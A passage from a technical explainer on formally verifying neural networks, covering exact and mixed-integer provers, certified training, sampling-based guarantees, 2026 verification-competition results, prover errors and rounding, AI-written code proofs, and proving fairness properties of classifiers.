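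If there are no such values, the rule is true. If the solver finds values that also satisfy the ReLU relations, they form a counterexample. Otherwise the prover picks one neuron and repeats the search twice, first with the neuron fixed as active and then with it fixed as inactive. For f ≤ 2.2, the solver might return x1 = x2 = 1 with neuron outputs of 2 and 1. These add up to 3, but the second neuron's output should be ReLU(0) = 0. Fixing the second neuron gives the same two cases as before, and neither has a solution.

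Mixed-integer programming instead gives each unstable neuron a switch d that must be 0 or 1. If the pre-activation z lies between l and u, the output a must satisfy

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·d, a ≤ z − l·(1 − d).

Setting d = 1 forces a = z (the active case), and setting d = 0 forces a = 0 (the inactive case). The solver then maximises f under these constraints and finds that the maximum is exactly 2.

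Such solvers normally begin by letting d take any value from 0 to 1. For the second neuron in the running example, the last two constraints are then a ≤ d and a ≤ z2 + 1 − d. Adding them and dividing by 2 gives a ≤ (z2 + 1)/2, the linear bound from earlier. The solver therefore starts from the same over-approximation and removes the error by trying values of d, so this method is closely related to branch and bound. The exact encoding also needs good values for l and u, which come from bound propagation.

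Exact methods are preferable when the network is small, or when a developer needs the true maximum rather than a yes-or-no answer. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks and branch and bound with linear bounds for the rest. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) compares methods of different precision on 20 queries about the ACAS Xu rule for an intruder directly ahead and approaching. Its exact method follows the precise set of possible outputs through the network, splitting the set at unstable neurons. Each query had a 900-second limit.

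| Method | Proved | Refuted | Unknown | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 | 3 | 17 | 0 |
| Over-approximation with linear constraints | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Exact | 8 | 3 | 0 | 9 |

The method with linear constraints took 0.69 seconds per query on average and proved two more cases than the exact method. More time would not change its seven "unknown" verdicts, but it could allow the exact method to settle its nine remaining queries. It therefore makes sense to run the faster method first and use the exact one only on the queries left unknown. The NNV team did roughly this in the 2026 competition.

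### Why refuting is often cheaper than proving

All three methods in the table refuted the rule three times, including the interval method, which proved nothing. Refuting a rule takes only one bad input, and a prover can look for one without analyzing the others. A common technique, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves an input in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation, and returns the input to the allowed set whenever it leaves. In the running example, f grows fastest at (0.5, 0.2) if x1 increases. Following this direction to the edge of the square gives (1, 0.2), where f = 2, which refutes the rule f ≤ 1.9. Almost every other starting point also leads to an input where f = 2.

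Several provers in the competition first search for a counterexample and attempt a proof only if the search fails. The proof has to rule out a violation in every case. Isac and colleagues note that a counterexample can serve as its own proof, but a checkable proof that no violation exists has to reproduce the whole tree of cases. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), the size of this tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

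Refuting a property can take a lot of computing time when violations are rare. Swisa and Katz also ran 2,970 local robustness queries on one ACAS Xu network. With a one-hour limit per query, the best rule for choosing neurons led to 253 counterexamples and the worst led to 88. Searching in the wrong order for an hour therefore missed most of the violations found with the best rule.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

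A network that resists known attacks can still be almost impossible to verify. The usual way to make a network robust is adversarial training, which searches for small changes to each training image that fool the network and then trains it on the changed images. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained such a network on CIFAR-10. It classified 88.67% of the test images correctly, and still classified 72.41% correctly under a standard set of attacks that could change each colour value by up to 2/255. Yet the prover α,β-CROWN, given 1,000 seconds per image, could not prove robustness for any of the first ten. It returned "unknown" for these images, though the network may well be robust on most of them.

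Certified training addresses this by including bound propagation in training. For each image, it computes an upper bound on the worst error that any allowed change could cause, and adjusts the weights to reduce this bound. In the running example, the interval bound is too high because x2 enters the two neurons with opposite signs. If training reduced the weight on x2 from 1 to 0.2, the function would become ReLU(x1 + 0.2·x2) + ReLU(x1 − 0.2·x2). Its true maximum would still be 2, but the interval bound would fall from 3 to 2.2, so intervals alone would prove f ≤ 2.2. However, the function would also respond less to x2. Its value at (0, 1) would fall from 1 to 0.2, making it less accurate there if the correct value is 1.

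Training on interval bounds alone costs a lot of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with the same allowed change, Melis and colleagues list 67.49% accuracy for this method, with 55.99% of the test images both correctly classified and proved robust. Newer methods mix the two kinds of training, for example by minimising

(1 − λ) · (error on the attacked image) + λ · (interval bound on the worst error).

Melis and colleagues use a variant in which the new network learns to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher" on the attacked images. The table compares each teacher with the network that learned from it. TinyImageNet is a harder collection of photographs.

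| Images and allowed change | Teacher's accuracy | New network's accuracy | New network: correct and proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 28.19% |

Making a classifier verifiable reduces its accuracy almost not at all on handwritten digits, but by 9 to 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, found a similar trade-off with a related method. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, accuracy fell from 88.23% to 81.55%, while the share of the first 500 images proved robust rose from 1.2% to 64.4%.

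These methods train on intervals, the loosest bounds available, because tighter bounds give worse results in training. De Palma attributes this to intervals being smoother and more continuous, and so easier to optimise. A branch-and-bound prover then uses tight bounds to check the finished network.

The weight λ must be chosen carefully. On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues varied it between 0.0005 and 0.05. As λ decreased, accuracy rose steadily. The share of images proved robust also rose at first, but it collapsed once λ fell below a certain point.

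All these percentages are averages over a test set, so they do not show whether certified training lowers accuracy equally for all kinds of input. A developer whose data include a small group should measure that group's accuracy before and after certified training.

### Sampling instead of proving

Some networks are too large for any of these methods. For them, several tools offer "probabilistic verification", which draws sample inputs and makes a statistical statement about the rest. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, set out the difference. A deterministic method computes a set R such that f(x) is in R for every x in the input set. A probabilistic method assumes a distribution W over the input set and computes a set R such that, for x drawn from W,

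Pr[f(x) in R] ≥ 1 − ε.

The number 1 − ε is the coverage. A statistical technique called conformal inference can achieve a chosen coverage without any knowledge of how the network works:

1. Draw m calibration inputs from W.
2. Compute a score for each. In the running example, the score can be f(x) itself.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position ℓ = (m + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as the threshold.

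A new input from W then has a score no higher than the threshold with probability at least 1 − ε. Suppose W is uniform over the square, m is 999 and ε is 0.01. The threshold is the 990th smallest score, which will usually be close to 1.98. The method then reports that f ≤ 1.99 holds with probability at least 99%, which is correct because the bound fails on only about 0.5% of the square. A prover would refute the same bound with the counterexample (1, 0).

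The probability in this statement covers the draw of the calibration inputs as well as the new input, so an unlucky calibration sample can produce a threshold whose coverage is too low. Hashemi and colleagues therefore add a confidence level, the probability that the calibration sample yields a threshold with the required coverage. If the threshold is the largest of the m scores, the chance that coverage falls below 1 − ε is at most (1 − ε)^m. The same calculation gave the 7% chance that 50 inputs would include no violation of f ≤ 1.9. Reaching 99.9% coverage with 99.9% confidence takes 6,905 samples, or 9,230 if the threshold is the second-largest score.

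Tumlin and colleagues checked three robustness properties of TinyYOLO, a network that finds objects in images, using 9,230 samples and about two minutes per query. A network with many outputs needs a set rather than a single threshold, so their tool first fits a simpler model whose output set it can compute. It then uses the calibration inputs to calculate how much to enlarge that set to account for the difference between the two models.

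The tool reported "unsatisfiable" for all three properties, which is also what a prover reports when it has proved a property. But the enlarged set may omit some real outputs, so the result holds only with the stated coverage and confidence. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition entry, SobolBox, that also reports "unsatisfiable" based on samples, and its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". Anyone who relies on such a result needs to know whether it came from a proof or from samples.

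At 99.9% coverage, about 1,000 of every million inputs from W may produce outputs outside the set, and all of these outputs may violate the specification. The guarantee also does not limit how far outside the set they fall. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) examines what other conditions the system and the distribution must meet for high coverage to imply that the computed set is close to the real one.

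The guarantee also depends on W. An attacker chooses inputs deliberately, and ordinary users' inputs may differ from the calibration sample. If the calibration inputs are uniform over the square but every deployed input has x1 = 1, then f is always 2, and the rule that seemed to hold 99% of the time fails every time.

Coverage is an average over W, so it protects small groups poorly. The lender's smaller group makes up 40 of 20,040 records, or 0.2%. If W has the same proportions, a guarantee with 99% coverage can be correct even if every output for that group lies outside the set. Even 99.9% coverage allows the method to miss half of the group.

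## What a proof costs and how far to trust the prover

Before verifying a network, a developer needs to know how many queries a prover can settle in the time available and how often it is wrong. The best public evidence on both comes from the 2026 verification competition, in which Ladner and colleagues ran 13 provers on rented Amazon cloud machines of equal cost. Ten of the provers used a machine with a 24-gigabyte graphics processor (GPU).

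The main track of the 2026 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 instances with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers describe it as "vibe-coded" because they created it with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, over two months. These totals can't be compared with those from earlier years, because the benchmarks differ. The main track had 24 benchmarks in 2026, while *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), lists 16 for the year before.

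### Time and size

The time limits in the main track add up to 132 hours, or 141 seconds per instance on average. At that limit, checking the lender's 20,040 regions around training records would take one machine up to 33 days. The actual time would probably be much shorter, because a prover stops as soon as it has an answer. α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of its ACAS Xu proofs.

Queries that time out can use up much of the computing budget. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries about six image classifiers produced by certified training. After 1,000 seconds each, 2,994 queries were still unresolved, and this 5% took 832 hours of running time.

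Kaulen's results also show how timeouts can distort a comparison between networks. On CIFAR-10, with an allowed change of 2/255, a wider version of one network was more accurate (85.37% against 83.54%), but it was proved robust on a smaller share of images (60.28% against 66.04%). The wider network isn't necessarily less robust, because the prover timed out on 14.33% of its queries, against 6.58% of the other's. If the property held for every query that timed out, the wider network would be ahead, 74.6% to 72.6%.

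It also matters which queries time out. A timeout rate of 5% could leave every region of the lender's smaller group undecided.

The number of parameters, the weights that training adjusts, is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Time limit per instance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
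| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| ViT (small vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 1,200 s on average | 18 of 18 |

VGG-16 is by far the largest of these networks, but it had the longest time limit, and some of its specifications allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are much smaller and account for 77 of the 209 unsolved instances. Their success rate of 61.5% is not typical either, because the benchmark's designers removed the images that a simple attack or simple linear bounds could settle.

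For easy problems, a developer may not need an elaborate prover. SuperSimple, an entry intended as a baseline, searches for a counterexample, tries linear bounds and then stops, without using branch and bound. It still solved 1,551 instances, including 149 of 150 on a set of malware classifiers, though it proved nothing on CIFAR-100.

### Why the cost grows

Searching for a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete. A solution is easy to check, but an algorithm that was fast in every case would also solve a large family of other problems that have no known fast algorithm. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "a or b or not c".

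A neuron can compute whether such a clause is true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when the clause above is false and 0 when it is true. With one such neuron per clause, the outputs add up to 0 exactly when every clause is true. Network inputs can also be fractions, which the encoding excludes by requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be 0 for each input x, since this expression is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Any prover that could quickly decide every query about ReLU networks could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT.

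NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and it does not prove that even those need exponential time. The competition benchmark SAT ReLU encodes 100 random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables in roughly this way, and four provers solved all of them.

In practice, much of the difficulty comes from unstable neurons, because these are the ones that a prover may have to split. Two networks can compute the same function and differ greatly in this respect. In the running example, the first neuron is always active, but one could replace it with

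x1 + x2 = 1 + ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2).

The function stays the same, but two unstable neurons replace a stable one. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen's tool Relusplitter makes such changes to existing networks to produce harder benchmarks. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances in the resulting benchmark, while PyRAT solved 94 and NNV 57.

Memory is another limit. Standard bound propagation keeps both the network's weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds on a single GPU (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). The coefficients can take up more space than the weights. VGG-16 has 150,528 input values, so bounding 4,096 neurons in terms of the inputs takes 617 million coefficients, more than four times the number of weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques for training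 large models to divide such matrices among several GPUs. This makes room for larger networks but does not reduce the number of cases that branch and bound may have to examine.

### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are harder to bound than plain ReLU networks because their central operation, attention, multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. Multiplying a number between −1 and 1 by itself gives a result between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic that treats the two factors as unrelated allows anything from −1 to 1. These errors accumulate from layer to layer. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a method with tighter bounds, which proves robustness in many cases where earlier methods fail. The method's advantage grows with the depth of the network.

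The transformers in the competition are still very small. They have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and their designers replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with a simpler one.

The proofs in the safeNLP benchmark cover a small classifier, not the language model that supplies its input. The language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the classifier, which has 128 hidden neurons, labels it, for example as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot. The designers generated variants of each sentence, including paraphrases, and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The prover checks whether the classifier gives every point in the box the same label. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved this for 418 boxes and found violations in the other 662. A violation may be a point that corresponds to no sentence, and a paraphrase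 that the designers did not generate may lie outside the box.

No benchmark in the main track involves a proof about a model that generates text. Research on such proofs has begun. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper by Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen that aims to bound large GPT models. For now, a developer who wants a proof about a language application can get one for a small component such as the safeNLP classifier, but has to check the language model by other means.

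### Wrong verdicts

Eight of the 13 provers had at least one main-track result that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample.

| Prover | Penalised results | Benchmarks where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | safeNLP (661), sixteen others (294) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54), three others (4) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
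| ACT | 10 | a benchmark on distorted digits (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN (generated images) |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The organisers' penalty totals count false proofs and invalid counterexamples together. A false proof is dangerous because the network's developer may ship a network that violates its specification. An invalid counterexample does less harm because the developer can run the network on it and see that the output meets the specification. Agate's developer blames a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples, so its 955 penalties do not mean 955 false proofs.

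Under the competition's scoring, one error cancels 15 correct answers. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 safeNLP instances but scored −3,270, which counted as zero. On SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN solved 59 of 60 instances and Vibecheck solved 53, but Vibecheck scored higher because it made no errors.

For most instances, however, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a false proof is detected only if another prover finds a counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, for example, ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the instances with counterexamples that an attack could find, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound provers as a result. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but it had ten penalised results elsewhere, so a developer should want confirmation before relying on the additional 77.

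Two benchmarks test provers on instances with known answers. Each network in SAT ReLU corresponds to a formula whose satisfiability is known, and half of the formulas are satisfiable. SoundnessBench includes specifications with deliberately hidden counterexamples that are hard for standard attacks to find. A prover that returns "proved" for one of these is wrong, even if no other tool finds the violation. NeuralSAT answered all 100 SAT ReLU instances correctly but had eight penalised results on SoundnessBench, so passing one such test does not establish that a prover is sound.

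A developer can apply the same idea by planting a violation in a copy of the network or specification and checking that the prover finds it. A second prover also helps, especially if it shares little code with the first. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN both calculate their bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, so a bug in that library could make both provers' bounds wrong.

### Rounding

Most provers model the network with exact real arithmetic, but a computer rounds after almost every operation, so a property can be proved correctly and still be false for the deployed network. Suppose both inputs of the running example are at most 0.85. Then f ≤ 1.7 in exact arithmetic, because neither 2·x1 nor x1 + x2 can exceed 1.7. But a computer using standard 64-bit floating-point numbers calculates f(0.85, 0.21) as 1.7000000000000002, because it rounds up x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 and then rounds up their sum.

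Such a tiny excess is usually harmless, but rounding errors can build up over many layers, and even a tiny error can change a classifier's decision when its two highest scores are almost equal. The simplest remedy is to leave a margin. A developer who needs f ≤ 1.701 can prove f ≤ 1.7 instead, as long as rounding adds at most 0.001.

The prover's own calculations are also subject to rounding. α,β-CROWN computes its bounds with 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, so a bound could come out slightly too low. PyRAT's developers state that their tool accounts for rounding when it runs on a CPU, but they do not claim the same for GPUs.

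Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. Earlier competitions let a counterexample miss the specification's limits by a small tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.0001, a tool could submit the point (0.8501, 0), where f is 1.7002, against a correct proof that f ≤ 1.7 for inputs up to 0.85. The proof doesn't cover that point, so the two results don't conflict.

In 2026 the organisers therefore required a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. They ran the network on that input with one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If the output violated the specification exactly, the counterexample was correct and counted against any tool that had returned "proved". If the output fell short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still received full points, but the counterexample did not count against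 other tools.

This rule can still penalise a correct proof about real numbers. If ONNX Runtime rounded as described above, (0.85, 0.21) would be a valid counterexample to f ≤ 1.7. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that such borderline cases depend on the details of the calculation.

The alternative is to verify the program code, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* provides 912 C programs for testing this approach. The researchers established the correct verdicts in advance, partly by exhaustive testing, so they could recognise wrong answers from the verifiers. The software verifiers left most of the programs undecided, so this approach can't yet replace the usual provers.

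### Proofs that another program can check

Developers do not have to trust a large prover if a smaller program can check its proofs. In the running example, the proof of f ≤ 2.2 on the unit square has two cases. If x1 ≥ x2, a violation requires 2·x1 > 2.2, but multiplying x1 ≤ 1 by 2 gives 2·x1 ≤ 2. If x1 ≤ x2, a violation requires x1 + x2 > 2.2, but adding x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 gives x1 + x2 ≤ 2.

The written proof needs to record only the split and the multipliers, which are 2 in the first case and 1 and 1 in the second. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The checker multiplies and adds the inequalities, then confirms that each case ends in a contradiction and that the cases cover every input. This check doesn't depend on how the prover found the split or the multipliers, so bugs in the search cannot make the checker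 accept a false proof.

The prover Marabou can produce such proofs. In 2025, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues presented a separate checker for them, written in the theorem prover Imandra. The competition does not yet require checkable proofs, although Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Proof size is one obstacle. A checker would also still accept a correct proof of the wrong query, such as one where the developer wrote "and" instead of "or".

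### AI-written proofs of ordinary code

Proofs that a small program can check have long existed for hand-written code, but they took experts years to write. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), that proof took 20 person-years to write and is 200,000 lines long, for 8,700 lines of C code.

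AI models have since greatly reduced the work of producing such proofs. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, 2026).

The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library random data to try to make it crash. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that an automatic procedure turned each test into a formal statement, which Claude proved for every input up to 64 megabytes. A typical program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests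 had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat.

These proofs establish less than the one for seL4, which shows that the code does what its specification requires. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property as exiting normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. A library could satisfy this property and still return wrong results. The property holds for 239 entry points into the libraries, and only if the computer behaves like the proof's mathematical model of it. Claude proved more in some cases, for example that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to the published description of the format.

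Martin Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) explains why it is safe to let an AI model write proofs. If the model invents a step that does not follow, the proof checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. Vibecheck, by contrast, is a prover written by an AI model, and no separate checker examines its verdicts. None of its results were penalised, which is encouraging, but they cover only a set of test problems, and a bug could still affect others.

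Verifying compiled code removes another source of error, because the developer no longer has to trust the compiler. The security company Zellic has extended this approach to a complete Linux program for x86 processors, the kind in most PCs and servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents the machine-checked proof, which AI models and human experts produced together.

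The specification remains the weak point. In Philipp's *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an AI agent wrote 77,700 lines of security software under human supervision, and a prover confirmed 49,280 conditions about it. Supervising the agent cost 20 to 40 times less than verifying the code by hand. Several critical defects still escaped the proofs. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs become cheaper, the difficult part is choosing the specification, the model of the system and the assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification services, but Philipp's results support their argument.

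AI-written proofs could help with the ordinary code around a learned function, such as the part of the lender's program that rescales ages. If that code divided by the wrong number, a proof that it never crashes would still succeed, and the network would receive the wrong age for nearly every applicant. To catch the error, the developer would have to specify that for every age a from 18 to 100, the result must equal (a − 18)/82, up to rounding.

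## Proving fairness against a model of the population

The provers described so far can check a fairness rule that compares two people, because such a rule doesn't depend on how common those people are. A rule about selection rates is harder to check because it requires a model of the population as well as the function, and a rule proved for that model may not hold for the people who actually apply.

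### Comparing similar people

FairNNV, the fairness component of the tool NNV3, checks two rules about individual records. Counterfactual fairness, the loan rule from earlier, requires that changing only a sensitive attribute, such as gender, does not change the decision. Some definitions also change anything the attribute would have influenced, such as the applicant's college, but FairNNV keeps everything else fixed. Individual fairness requires the decision to stay the same even when the other attributes also vary within a radius ε of their recorded values.

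In the running example, let outputs above 1 again count as "high", and let x2 be the sensitive attribute. A record with x1 = 0.6 satisfies counterfactual fairness, because f is at least 2·x1 = 1.2 whatever x2 is. A record with x1 = 0.4 violates it, because f(0.4, 0) = 0.8 and f(0.4, 1) = 1.4. If x2 can only be 0 or 1, running the function twice is enough to check a single record without a prover.

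Individual fairness needs a prover because infinitely many inputs lie within the radius. For x1 = 0.6 and ε = 0.05, the prover has to show that f is above 1 on the whole box where x1 lies between 0.55 and 0.65 and x2 between 0 and 1. Interval bounds only give f ≥ 0.55, but linear bounds are enough to prove it. Since ReLU(x1 − x2) is never below x1 − x2, f is at least (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is at least 1.1. With ε = 0.1 the rule fails, because f(0.5, 0) = 1, which counts as low.

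Tumlin and colleagues tested FairNNV on two networks using Adult Census, a set of US census records for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. One network had two hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons, and the other had one hidden layer of 50. The table shows the share of sampled records for which FairNNV proved the rule, with the average time per record.

| Radius ε | Two layers: proved | Time | One layer: proved | Time |
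|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (counterfactual) | 89% | 0.78 s | 87% | 0.72 s |
| 0.01 | 87% | 0.89 s | 86% | 2.64 s |
| 0.03 | 81% | 1.40 s | 82% | 10.10 s |
| 0.05 | 69% | 2.17 s | 71% | 21.75 s |
| 0.07 | 50% | 3.41 s | 50% | 39.73 s |
| 0.10 | 22% | 5.53 s | 27% | 98.70 s |

Some decline is unavoidable, because any record close enough to the decision boundary fails. A large radius is also a doubtful definition of similarity. If ages are scaled to run from 0 to 1, as in the lender's program, a radius of 0.10 covers 8.2 years in either direction, and every other attribute can shift by a tenth of its range at the same time. It may be reasonable to give different decisions to two people who differ that much.

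The percentages are shares of sampled records, and each proof covers only the region around one record. If the records were a random sample of future applicants, 89% could serve as an estimate of the share whom the network will treat fairly, but it wouldn't be a proof.

### Training and repairing a network

Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, aim to guarantee fairness over the whole input space. Their rule lets only the sensitive attribute change, although they call it individual fairness. Proving it for an ordinary network is very difficult. They cite a test of the prover Fairify on 25 trained classifiers, in which it refuted the rule for 19, left 6 undecided and proved it for none. For one census classifier, Fairify divided the input space into 16,000 parts and spent 178 minutes on just 21 of them, finding violations in 15 and leaving 6 undecided.

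Zhang and Sun therefore start with a network that is already fair and try to keep it fair during training. A network whose weights are all zero is trivially fair because it gives everyone the same answer, but it can hardly learn, so they use tiny random weights instead. Fairify proved the rule for one such network on each of six datasets, taking between 2.3 and 38.1 minutes.

During training, the algorithm sometimes replaces a record's sensitive attribute with a different, random value. It sets the probability of replacement so that the attribute's effects on the weights cancel out on average. On the census data, this added 2.04% to the training time. Accuracy was on average about 0.83% lower than with ordinary training, but on Compas, a dataset about criminal reoffending, it fell from 72.53% to 67.75%. Changing the sensitive attribute never changed the trained networks' output on a test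 record. By comparison, changing gender left the output of an ordinarily trained network the same for only 25.6% of test records in a law-school dataset.

The guarantee for the finished network is weaker than the proof for the starting one. The main theorem is that an updated network "is expected to be individually fair", because the effects cancel on average over the random replacements, but a particular training run can deviate from that average. Zhang and Sun consider the trained networks proven fair and a final verification unnecessary. A developer who needs the property for every input should still run a prover on the finished network.

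Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, present a tool, ProF, that repairs a network after training. One of their examples is the network

y = 1 − 0.1·ReLU(x1 + 6·x2) − 0.1·ReLU(x1 − 6·x2),

which answers "yes" if y is at least 0. The sensitive attribute x1 ranges from 0 to 8, and x2 may vary between −1 and 1. The record (4, 0) gets a "yes" with y = 0.2, but the similar input (8, 1) gets a "no" with y = −0.6. Interval bounds show that neither ReLU can exceed 14. If the repair changes both weights from −0.1 to −1/28, then y is at least 1 − 28/28 = 0, and everyone in the region gets a "yes".

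This repair changes the weights more than necessary, because the two ReLUs cannot both reach 14 for the same input. Their sum is at most 16, so weights of −1/16 would be enough. ProF uses linear bounds to get closer to the smallest sufficient change. It first adjusts the earlier layers so that they produce similar values for similar people. A mixed-integer solver then finds the smallest change to the last layer that satisfies the bounds for all the chosen records.

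Ma and colleagues repaired networks using 100 training records each. Across nine combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, an average of 9.22% of these records had violations before the repair, and none did afterwards. The absence of violations is proved only for the regions around the 100 records. Elsewhere the improvement was measured, with the share of violations falling from 10.56% to 0.43% on the full datasets and from 4.79% to 0.33% on 100,000 random inputs. Four tools that search for discriminatory inputs found between 84% and 95% fewer on average after the repair. A repair took about 18 seconds and reduced accuracy by 2.27 percentage points on average.

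### Why selection rates need a population

The hiring tree described earlier satisfies counterfactual fairness but hires minority applicants at a lower rate. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, consider counterfactual fairness insufficient because a developer can satisfy it by withholding the sensitive attribute.

Group fairness depends on who applies as well as on the function, so no prover can establish it from the function alone. Suppose a function accepts some people and rejects others in each of two groups. If nearly all applicants from the first group are people it rejects, and nearly all from the second are people it accepts, the first group's selection rate divided by the second's is close to zero. With the opposite mix of applicants, the same function produces a very large ratio. Knowing the function's answer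 to every possible input therefore puts no limit on the ratio, unless the function gives everybody in a group the same answer.

*FairSquare* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) represents the population model as a short program that generates random applicants. For the hiring tree, this program draws college rank from a normal distribution with mean 25 and standard deviation 10, and years of experience from one with mean 10 and standard deviation 5. It then adds five to the college rank of minority applicants. The tree hires anyone from a top-five college, and anyone whose years of experience minus college rank is greater than −5.

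Under this model, the tree hires about 18.6% of majority applicants and 9.0% of minority applicants, a ratio of 0.48. The specification requires a ratio above 0.9, so the tool FairSquare proves that the tree violates it. Albarghouthi and colleagues then changed the tree to multiply experience by five before subtracting the rank, and FairSquare proved that the new tree meets the specification. It hires about 87% of majority applicants and 82% of minority applicants, a ratio of 0.95. The new tree also hires more than four times as many people, which the specification allows but the employer may not have wanted.

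### Computing or sampling the rates

FairSquare does not need the exact rates. It divides the input space into boxes, whose probabilities are easy to calculate, and uses them to bound each rate from below and above. The same method works for the rule that at most 5% of uniform inputs to the running example give f > 1.9, which is false because the true rate is 5.125%:

1. Every input with x1 above 0.95 gives f > 1.9. These inputs make up 5% of the square, so the rate is at least 5%.
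2. No input with both coordinates up to 0.95 does, and neither does any input with x1 up to 0.9 and x2 above 0.95. These two boxes cover 94.75% of the square, so the rate is at most 5.25%.
3. Only a small square remains, with x1 between 0.9 and 0.95 and x2 between 0.95 and 1. The prover cuts it into quarters. The quarter nearest to (1, 1) consists of violations and adds 0.0625 percentage points to the lower bound.

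The rate is now at least 5.0625%, which refutes the rule. For a ratio of selection rates, the prover bounds each rate this way and then the ratio. The bounds converge to the true value, so the method eventually reaches a verdict unless the ratio equals the threshold exactly. FairSquare finds its boxes with an SMT solver. Albarghouthi and colleagues noted in 2016 that the boxes can serve as a certificate, since another program can check that they lie in the right region and then sum their probabilities.

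The FairSquare benchmark has 39 problems, each combining a classifier with a population model. The classifiers are very small: decision trees with up to 44 nodes, support vector machines (which here choose between two answers using a weighted sum), and neural networks with at most two hidden neurons. *Quantifying Program Bias* (2017), a preprint about FairSquare, reports that the tool proved 21 problems fair and 11 unfair with a limit of 900 seconds each. Several of the decision trees were unfair even though none of them used the applicant's sex as an input.

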